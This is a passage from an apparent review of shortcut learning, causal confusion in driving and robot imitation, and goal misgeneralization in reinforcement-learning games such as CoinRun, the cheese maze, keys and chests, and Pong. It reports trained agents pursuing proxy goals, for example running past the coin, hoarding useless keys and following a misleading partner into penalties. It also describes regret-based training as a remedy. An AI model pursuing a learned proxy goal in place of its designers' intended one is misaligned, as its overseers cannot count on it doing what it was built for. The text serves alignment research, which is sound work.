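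With 10 hours of training data, the extra branch raised the success rate in the new town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. These figures cover every cause of failure, so they do not isolate the effect on inertia. Codevilla and colleagues still found cars that got stuck. The control branch continues to receive the measured speed, and nothing in the method prevents it from relying on that input.

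### Better prediction, worse driving

Other networks receive a longer record of the car's past. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained a network to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. The network received the image from a front-facing camera and an overhead map of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which a separate network drew from that image. In some versions, the map also showed where the car had recently been. The network chose among nine actions, each combining a direction (left, straight or right) with a speed (fast, slow or stop).

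They first measured how well each version predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings, using perplexity, which is lower when the network gives those actions higher probability. They then let each version drive ten times at each of eight new locations. If a car got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over briefly and they counted an intervention.

| Overhead map | Own past positions shown | Perplexity | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
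|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

With the map that turns with the car, adding past positions lowered perplexity from 0.989 to 0.834. If these figures use natural logarithms, the network's typical probability for the expert's action rose from about 37% to 43%. Yet the car went only about half as far between interventions and collided almost twice as often. Results varied widely between runs, but the pattern was the same with both kinds of map. The rise in collisions shows that the harm was not limited to cars that failed to restart. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit to the situations the expert encountered.

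In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) note that two consecutive camera frames often reveal what the driver just did. For example, if the scene hasn't shifted, the car is probably still braking. A network that receives several frames can therefore work out the previous action and repeat it, even if it isn't given past positions and speed. They call this the copycat problem, and expect it when an expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal past actions.

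They tested for it on six simulated robots, including Hopper and Walker2d. They hid the robots' velocities, so a single observation showed only joint positions, and gave the clones two observations at a time. They then trained a small network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If the clones were reacting to their surroundings as the expert did, their actions should have been about as hard to predict as the expert's. In all six tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict. On Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth of what it was for the expert.

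The copying was visible in the robots' movements. A cloned Walker2d fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, never started to move. Across the six tasks, clones whose actions were more predictable tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

### Hiding the past

An early remedy comes from ChauffeurNet, a driving network that Waymo researchers trained on about 60 days of real driving. It receives an overhead drawing of the road, with the car's past positions shown as a trail of dots, and predicts where the car should go next. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018, *ChauffeurNet*) describe how such a network could fail at stop signs. The expert always slows down before stopping, so the network could learn to stop only when the dots show that the car is already slowing. It would then never begin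 to slow when driving alone, so it would never stop.

To prevent this, they removed the trail from half of the training examples and left only the car's current position. In those examples, the network can predict a stop only from the stop sign or some other feature of the road. In the other half, the trail is still present and still predicts the expert well. The network could still learn to use the road features only when the trail is missing and to copy the trail when it is present, as it always is when the car is driving.

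The finished system drove a real car and handled stop signs and traffic lights. Bansal and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, so this result does not show how much the missing trails contributed. They shifted some recorded paths by up to half a metre so that the network could learn to return to its lane, and they penalised predicted collisions.

Wen and colleagues tried a version of this remedy on their six robots by applying dropout, which randomly blanks inputs during training, to the earlier observation. It performed worse than plain cloning in five of the six tasks. They suggest that dropout suits a misleading input in a single known place, whereas here the network infers the previous action from many numbers at once. The test may understate how well ChauffeurNet's method works, since an ordinary dropout layer blanks individual numbers, while Bansal and colleagues removed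 the whole trail.

The remedy that Wen and colleagues propose keeps the earlier observation and tries to remove only the information that allows copying. It uses three networks:

- The encoder turns the observations into a summary e.
- The decoder predicts the expert's next action from the summary.
- The adversary tries to work out the expert's previous action from the summary, and training rewards the encoder for making it fail.

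The next action is usually the same as the previous one, so an encoder that removed everything related to the previous action would also remove much of what the decoder needs. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct next action as an input. While a car waits at a red light, the next action is to brake, which already suggests that the previous action was also to brake, so there is no benefit to removing the previous action from the encoder's summary. When the light turns green, the next action is to accelerate. A summary that still reveals that the car was braking then helps the adversary, so the encoder learns to remove that information.

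Training combines these aims in one expression, which the encoder and decoder try to make small and the adversary tries to make large:

error in a_t + λ × information in e − α × adversary's error in a_{t−1}

Here a_t is the expert's next action, a_{t−1} is the previous one, and λ and α weight the terms. The middle term is an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the summary and penalises the encoder for every bit it passes on. This discourages the encoder from keeping other irrelevant details.

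The table below gives the average reward per episode. Higher is better. The Reacher scores are all negative, so the best one is the closest to zero.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with dropout | Two, with adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
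| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The adversarial method improved on plain cloning in every task, coming close to the expert on Ant and HalfCheetah but gaining little on Humanoid. It also beat the 2019 mask search in the four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run both, although only the mask search interacted with the environment, for 100 rounds. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did much better on Walker2d, scoring 2,170.

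Giving the adversary the next action made a large difference. Without it, scores on Ant and HalfCheetah fell slightly below those of plain cloning, which suggests that the encoder had removed information the robot needed.

Wen and colleagues also checked what the encoder had removed on Hopper, using a version without the bottleneck. A new network given the summary and the next action could predict the previous action no better than a network given only the next action. On held-out data, this version predicted the expert's next action with more than ten times the error of the plain clone, but it earned more than twice the plain clone's reward.

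These robots received a short list of joint positions. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant when the input was camera images, as in driving.

### Giving more weight to the moment the light changes

Several of the same researchers turned to images the following year. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, begin by asking when training will favour copying. Suppose a policy that only copies fails in a fraction ε of the frames, the "changepoints" at which the expert does something new, and that each failure adds an error of 1. Its average error is then ε. Training will prefer it to the policy that would drive best if

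average error of the best-driving policy > ε

The policy that drives best also makes errors on the recordings, because images are hard to interpret and demonstrations are noisy. During the wait at the red light, only one frame in 300 is a changepoint, so ε is about 0.003. If the policy that responds to the light has an average error of 0.01, training will favour copying. The inequality depends on the proportion of changepoints, so recording ten times as much of the same kind of driving does not change it.

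Wen and colleagues make the changepoints count for more:

1. They train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone, without any images.
2. They record its squared error in each frame. The error is small while the car waits and large when it moves off.
3. They turn the errors into weights, for example by giving a fixed higher weight to the frames with the largest errors and a weight of 1 to the rest.
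4. They train the driving network as usual, but multiply its error in each frame by that frame's weight.

If the frame in which the light turns green gets a weight of 10, the copying policy's average error rises to 10/309, or about 0.032. The policy that responds to the light still averages 0.01 if its errors are spread evenly over the frames, so training now favors it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some other policy might beat both.

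Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset. Unlike ALICE, the method doesn't need a simulator, and it also doesn't need further answers from the expert. Wen and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with on three simulated robots controlled from images, and that it let a CARLA driver use past frames effectively. In one recorded drive, an ordinary clone made its largest errors in the same frames as the network whose only input was past actions, which supports their view that the clone was copying past actions.

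A large error in step 2 means only that the expert did something unexpected, which could be a reaction to a green light or a foot slipping on the pedal. The method gives extra weight to the frame in either case, so it works best when the demonstrations contain few mistakes.

### Subtracting familiar patterns from a driving system

Recent driving systems often predict how other road users will move before planning the car's own path. These predictions can also have a kind of inertia problem, because in most recordings a vehicle in a straight lane keeps going straight. *CausalVAD*, a 2026 paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, shows a planning system called VAD attending to the straight lane markings while a bus cuts in front of the car.

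The paper's remedy uses a formula from causal inference known as backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

S is what the system has detected, Y is its prediction, and z is the surrounding context, such as the layout of the lanes. In ordinary recordings, some contexts nearly always accompany certain detections. The formula removes this association by averaging over all contexts, weighting each by how common it is overall.

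A large network has too many possible contexts to add up, so the method approximates the sum. It first runs a trained VAD system over the data and sorts the system's internal descriptions of objects, lanes and vehicle movements into 19 typical patterns. It then trains a modified system with these patterns fixed. For each new description, the modified system estimates the part that matches the patterns and subtracts some of it, with a learned gate controlling the amount. In the bus example, subtracting the typical straight-lane pattern makes the slight sideways movement more prominent.

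*CausalVAD* describes this as a workable approximation, not a proof that the method identifies true causes. The patterns represent what is common in the data, which can include good reasons for an action as well as spurious ones. The gate that selects what to subtract learns from the same recordings.

On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the method reduced the average error in the planned path from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. The researchers also tested both systems, without retraining them, in a simulator called Bench2Drive, where VAD completed 14.2% of its routes and the modified system completed 19.4%. When the researchers reported the car's speed as zero regardless of its actual speed, the completion rates fell to 2.3% and 4.5%, so both systems still depended heavily on the reported speed.

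It is hard to tell from this how much of that dependence is a fault. A good driver with a broken speedometer would also drive worse, and *CausalVAD* predicts that a sound causal model will make more errors when the reported speed contradicts what the cameras show. The modified system did better than VAD at every altered speed except 100 metres per second, where neither completed a route, but it also did better when the speed was unaltered. When the researchers added strong noise to the descriptions of other vehicles, the modified system's collision rate rose by a factor of about 3.5, from 0.11% to 0.38%, and VAD's rose by a factor of just over 4.

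### When a task needs the missing input

The simplest way to stop a network from misusing an input is to remove that input, but this can hurt performance. A clone with a single observation cannot infer its previous action, so it has no copycat problem, but it also cannot tell how fast its joints are moving. On HalfCheetah it scored −38, compared with 820 for the clone that had two observations and a tendency to copy. Of the six robot tasks, the single-observation clone did slightly better only on Humanoid. *CausalVAD* similarly objects that dropout on a car's own speed discards valid information along with the misleading part.

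Shao and colleagues treat the inertia and copycat problems as special cases of their framework for hidden causes. Their method uses older history as an instrumental variable. Like the adversarial method, it aims to change what the network learns from history while keeping that history as input.

Engineers face the same choice with robot arms. An arm's policy usually receives the arm's joint positions, and often the view from a wrist camera. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, list joint state among the features that can reveal which task a robot is performing in the training data. If the arm starts raised in every demonstration of one task and lowered in every demonstration of another, a policy can choose the task from the joint positions and ignore the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues note that removing such inputs can help a policy generalize,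 but that permanently removing them takes away information other tasks may require. For instance, an arm reaching into a cupboard may have to rely on its joint positions because no camera can see its hand.

One recent system, AC-VLA, removes the wrist camera's input only while the gripper is closed, so the robot still has the close-up view when reaching for an object. But a robot putting a key into a lock also has its gripper closed, and the wrist camera may have the best view of the keyhole.

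## A game agent that runs past the coin

An agent trained by reinforcement learning practises the task itself, so it soon loses reward if it follows a rule like braking only when the brake light is on. But practice cannot correct a rule that earns full reward in every training episode. Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced such rules, and they describe their results as the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning.

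### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates every level, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In one of these games, CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

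An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this, so the coin had some influence on their behavior. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

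In the maze game, a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. The agent learned to find its way to that corner and kept going there when the cheese was somewhere else.

A variant of the maze game removed position as a clue and tested whether the agent followed colour or shape. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place. In the test, the maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there). Training had favoured neither choice, because going to the line and going to the yellow thing had earned the same reward. The result is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, but good generalization if they wanted it to collect yellow things.

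In the keys and chests game, the agent walks through a maze picking up keys, and each chest it opens uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and an agent did well by hunting for keys and opening chests along the way. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions. In a level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, but the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the display of collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick those up.

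The coin was at the end of the level only because the designers had put it there, but an agent needs keys to open chests. The agent had learned to pursue this means to the goal even after it stopped being useful, like the grid-world agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

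### Why 100,000 levels were not enough

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires:

1. The training environment varies enough for the agent to acquire skills that work in new places. Otherwise it tends to memorise moves, which stop working when anything changes.
2. Some proxy goal goes together with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it later.

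The 100,000 CoinRun training levels differed in layout, enemies and obstacles, which taught the agent to cope with new levels. But the coin was at the end of every level, so training gave the agent no evidence about whether to head for the coin or for the end.

The two conditions do not guarantee the failure, because training could also have produced an agent that heads for the coin and earns full reward. Which rule the agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues think the conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real-world problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They compare the failure to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

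When the researchers put the coin at a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. The incentive in the 2% case was small. An agent that always ran right, never died and hit a misplaced coin one time in three would average about 9.87 points per level, compared with 10 for an agent that always went to the coin. That difference was enough to change what the agents learned, even though training on 100,000 levels where both strategies earned the same reward had not changed it.

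Shah and colleagues also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find it anywhere in the level. The maze game required more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at varying positions within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. The two experiments used different games, algorithms and networks, so it is hard to say why one needed more variation than the other. A designer could not have predicted from the CoinRun result how much variation the maze would need.

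These remedies also require the designer to know which feature to vary. Regret-based training is meant to automatically find the levels that reveal a misgeneralized goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests it in grid worlds.

### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains two functions together. The actor, which is the policy, chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much more reward the agent will earn from its current situation. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again.

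One might expect the critic to encode the agent's goal and the actor to carry it out. Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun critic had learned by giving it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they calculated how strongly each pixel affected the estimate, they found that the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

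They then changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated highly, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after it.

The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to reaching the wall instead of the coin, and the actor had learned to move right instead of aiming for the wall. In training, every successful run ended at the coin beside the wall, so all three goals led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough to correct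 the agent's behaviour.

### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that ignores the coin and an agent that gets stuck on the way to it both score zero. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues adapted a formal method from a 2018 paper by Orseau, McGill and Legg. The method compares two explanations of an agent's path.

Under the first explanation, the path comes from an "agent" that is heading for some goal. For each possible goal R, we calculate how probable the observed path τ would be if the policy were pursuing R. We then average over all the goals, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand, η(R):

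p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

The alternative is that the path comes from a "device", a fixed set of reactions with no destination. We calculate the same kind of average over all possible devices d:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

These averages are called the agent mixture and the device mixture. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are more probable, on average, under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. Bayes' rule can then be used to infer which goal the policy was probably pursuing, by giving more weight to goals that make the observed path more likely.

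The definition was tested in a 20-by-20 grid world, where each possible goal is a square to reach. An agent takes the shortest route to its goal square, apart from some random moves. A device reacts only to what is directly in front of it, which can be an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal. It can follow a rule such as "turn left at a wall", but it cannot find its way to a particular empty square wherever it starts.

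The researchers wrote simple rules to generate four kinds of path and calculated both mixtures for each. The two middle columns below give negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
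| Moves at random unless it comes across a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies the path to the wrong square as goal-directed with the same confidence as the path to the right one. For the capability failure, it assigns a probability of 0.0674 to an agent, which makes a device about 14 times as likely.

This shows that the definition can separate clear cases, but the researchers constructed the paths to be clear cases rather than taking them from a trained network. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to use in practice, because someone has to list the possible goals and decide how plausible each one is, and the sums quickly become too big to compute in a large environment. In the video games, they instead proposed a goal that seemed to fit the behaviour. They then used the permeable wall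 to test one such proposal against another.

### Following a partner into penalties

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to cause the failure. Shah and colleagues also describe an unplanned case, in the agent mentioned earlier that visits coloured spheres. Other researchers had trained this agent to learn from a partner, but the partner can also mislead it.

The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape full of obstacles and has to visit spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for going to the correct next sphere, loses reward for going to a wrong one, and receives its past reward as an input. In some training episodes, it can follow a partner to the right spheres without trial and error. The partner may disappear partway through, and the agent then has to continue from memory.

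The reward depends only on the spheres the agent visits itself, so the agent earns nothing for staying near the partner. (A separate part of the training does require it to predict the partner's location.) But whenever the partner is present, following it earns the same reward as trying to visit the spheres in the correct order. The partner never makes a mistake in training, so the agent never gets a chance to learn to stop following after a penalty.

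In the test, the partner stays for the whole episode and visits the spheres in the worst possible order. An agent with the intended goal would follow the partner until it received a penalty at a wrong sphere, then start exploring for itself. The trained agent keeps following and ends with a heavily negative score, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually score 0 or 1.

The researchers who built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn when following is worthwhile.

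### Pong agents that watch the other paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle is nearly always level with the ball. A learner can therefore return the ball by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the researchers found that the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Over 100,000 recorded frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of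 99.6%. The researchers add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

To check whether ordinary neural-network agents did the same, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, a common diagnostic tool that highlights the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed this problem. They had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent playing properly. The maps show that an object affects the decision but not how the network uses it.

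Earlier work had come close to identifying the problem, which Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent that beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, and the paper concludes that it had overfitted to that opponent. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared opponents that always follow the ball with opponents that follow it only when it is coming towards them. Agents trained against the first kind scored better, and the paper suggests that they were using the opponent's paddle as an additional sign of where the ball was. Hiding the paddle tested this suggestion experimentally.

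The readable agents work from a list of objects, so Delfosse and colleagues could fix the problem simply by deleting the opponent from the list and training again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for those that had the opponent on their list, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. The Pong agents didn't need the misleading input, whereas removing the earlier observation in the simulated robot tasks usually made the clones worse.

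Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a similar test in Pong on agents trained with six algorithms. They kept the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, which makes no difference to a player who watches the ball. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent holds still |
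|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score changed little relative to the measurement uncertainty. Blüml and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how IMPALA collects experience and updates its policy, but they did not test these features separately.

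They also changed other Atari games in ways meant to make them easier or keep them about as hard. To check this, they had about 130 people each learn one of 15 games and then play an altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, including Pong. The agents' scores mostly fell, sometimes in games that had become trivial. In Freeway, for instance, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the PPO agent's score dropped from 31 to about 8 when all the cars stood still.

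Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts and that their policies are misaligned with the task. The agents' scores are good evidence of the shortcuts but don't show whether the agents were pursuing other goals. An agent that fails to get its chicken across between parked cars may not be pursuing any goal. In Pong, an agent that lines up perfectly with a motionless paddle will lose, and so will one that moves at random.

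### Does "goal" mean more than "spurious cue"?

Delfosse and colleagues regard this kind of misalignment as shortcut learning in reinforcement learning. On that view, the word "goal" may be unnecessary. We could say that the end of the level predicted reward in training and that the CoinRun agent relied on it. Calling the end of the level the agent's goal seems only to suggest, in addition, that the agent wants to get there, which nobody has shown.

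Shah and colleagues' broad definition is especially open to this objection. They apply it to a language model prompted with ten example sums, each with two unknowns. When asked for 6 + 2, the model first asked what 6 was, and they describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. They also apply the definition to an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolf pictures, and describe its goal as detecting snow. This description seems to add little to saying that snow was a spurious cue.

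Langosco and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization resembles the use of unreliable features in supervised learning, but argue that reinforcement learning lets us separate an agent's capabilities from its goal, which is difficult with a classifier. They also argue that the consequences differ, because an agent that fails at everything can only cause accidents through incompetence, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The agent that followed its partner into penalties is a small example of the second case.

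Describing an agent's goal can also let us make predictions that we couldn't make from the cue it relies on. If we know only that the CoinRun agent relies on the end of the level, we cannot tell what it will do when it can walk through the wall. The goals "move right" and "go to the wall" predict different behaviour in that case, and the experiment showed which prediction was correct.

The word "goal" is more useful in some of these cases than in others. The mouse has to take a different route through each maze to reach the same corner, so its behaviour is hard to summarise without mentioning the corner. In CoinRun, a reflex such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" would also take the character past the coin, and a system that follows such a reflex is closer to a device than to an agent in the formal definition. The word fits the Pong agents with an invisible opponent worst,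 because they relied on a spurious cue and played no better than chance without it, which is a capability failure.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a goal has to exist inside the network. Shah and colleagues don't require this, while Ngo and colleagues discuss internally represented goals, which are learned representations that play a role similar to a reward function. The games provide little evidence about whether agents have such goals. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

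All of these reinforcement-learning results come from video games and other simulations, so none shows a physical robot that learned from rewards competently pursuing the wrong goal. The two conditions that Langosco and colleagues propose could also hold for a physical robot, since it too needs varied training and may encounter proxies. Robot arms can reach for the place where an object stood in training, much as the mouse goes to the corner where the cheese used to be. But those arms learned from demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence of what a robot trained by reinforcement learning would do.

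## Training on the situations where the agent loses most

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the CoinRun levels made agents much less likely to miss it, but the researchers already knew to move the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a training method that does not require identifying the proxy goal in advance. The method concentrates on levels where the agent earns much less reward than it could.

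### Average score and regret

A level is one particular layout of a game, such as a maze with its walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese. The expected value V(π; θ) is the total reward that policy π earns on average in level θ, with later rewards counting slightly less. Regret is the gap between this and what the best possible policy would earn in the same level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

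Suppose the cheese is worth 1. If walls block every route to it, any mouse has a value of 0 in that level, but its regret is also 0. A mouse that ignores cheese it could easily reach has a regret close to 1.

A level is distinguishing if some policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly scores more than a chosen constant C below the best possible score on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. For example, if the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and training on it does not discourage the mouse from following the proxy.

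Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average value over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and a full success is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on the other 99%. Even if it scores nothing on the distinguishing levels, it loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can leave its behaviour unchanged. Its regret on a single distinguishing level can still be 1.

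A theorem in the paper generalizes this example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in use, and ε how far average performance may be below the best possible when training stops. If α ≤ ε, training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC in use. The proof shows only that this failure is possible. It constructs a policy that does what is best for the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, chooses behaviour that is also bad for the intended goal.

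The alternative is to minimise regret in the worst case, an objective called minimax expected regret:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

An adversary chooses Λ, which can be any mix of levels, after seeing the policy. The corner-seeking mouse does badly by this measure because the adversary can choose a mix of mazes in which the cheese is never in the corner.

A second theorem states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also scores within ε of the best possible average in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy can then play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.

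The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot observe everything. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy can avoid regret in both. The adversary may then concentrate on levels with unavoidable regret, leaving the agent with little training on levels where its regret is smaller but avoidable.

Some of the levels where the agent scores lowest are impossible to solve. When the researchers trained on the lowest-scoring levels in the corner maze, for most training mixes about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels it could draw from. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero when no agent could have done better.

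### How the adversary finds its levels

The standard method, domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed mix throughout training. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods. One is a version of prioritized level replay (PLR), which alternates between searching and training:

1. It generates levels from the ordinary mix, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret in each.
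2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates.

The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training. Each copy has 12 small random changes, such as an added wall or a new starting position, and ACCEL keeps the copies where regret is high.

Both need to know the best score possible in a level. A practical estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved there. If the mouse once found misplaced cheese but now usually goes to the corner, the estimated regret is high and the level stays in the store. But if it has never found the cheese, the estimated regret is zero, and training is likely to discard a level the agent needs to practice. For comparison, the researchers also used a program that solves each maze and calculates the exact best score.

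### Corners, dishes and keys

The researchers built three mazes on 13-by-13 grids, modelled on Langosco and colleagues' games. In the first, the cheese is normally in the top left corner. In the second, it normally sits on a dish, and reaching the dish ends the episode whether or not the cheese is there. The third normally has three keys and ten chests, but its distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also did runs at 0% and 100%.

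Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower percentages. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, because it could fill its store with variations on the few distinguishing levels it found.

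These thresholds depend on how prominent the misleading cue is. In the dish maze, the agent's input included six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's. When the researchers included one copy of each, even domain randomization was somewhat robust at small shares.

Longer training helped domain randomization a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in the dish maze, it gradually stopped producing the failure after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time per training step, much less than the extra training would have required.

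At 0%, the regret-based methods failed too, because PLR had no distinguishing levels to store and ACCEL's edits never created any. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented the failure even at 0%. The designer had to let the program change the cheese's position, but did not have to know that the position was the problem.

The practical estimate of regret caused a different failure in the key maze, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate was misleading because chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to score high there by chance. In the corner maze, some trained mice also failed to find the cheese in certain places, although they found it elsewhere.

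A low score could also mean that the mouse could not navigate, so the researchers ran two other checks. The trained agents earned high rewards in ordinary levels, so they could navigate. In distinguishing levels, the researchers counted how often the mouse reached the corner or the dish, neither of which had ever earned reward in itself. Agents that did badly at the intended goal did well at the proxy. For the key maze, the researchers measured how many keys the agent carried, since any beyond three are useless when there are only three chests. This less direct measure followed the same pattern.

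### Asking which goal was meant

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to avoid this requirement by using ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. After ordinary CoinRun training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and received no reward. ACE compared recordings of this exploration with the training levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person can then choose between them by looking at a typical image for each. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version needed no human choice and maximised the average of the two functions.

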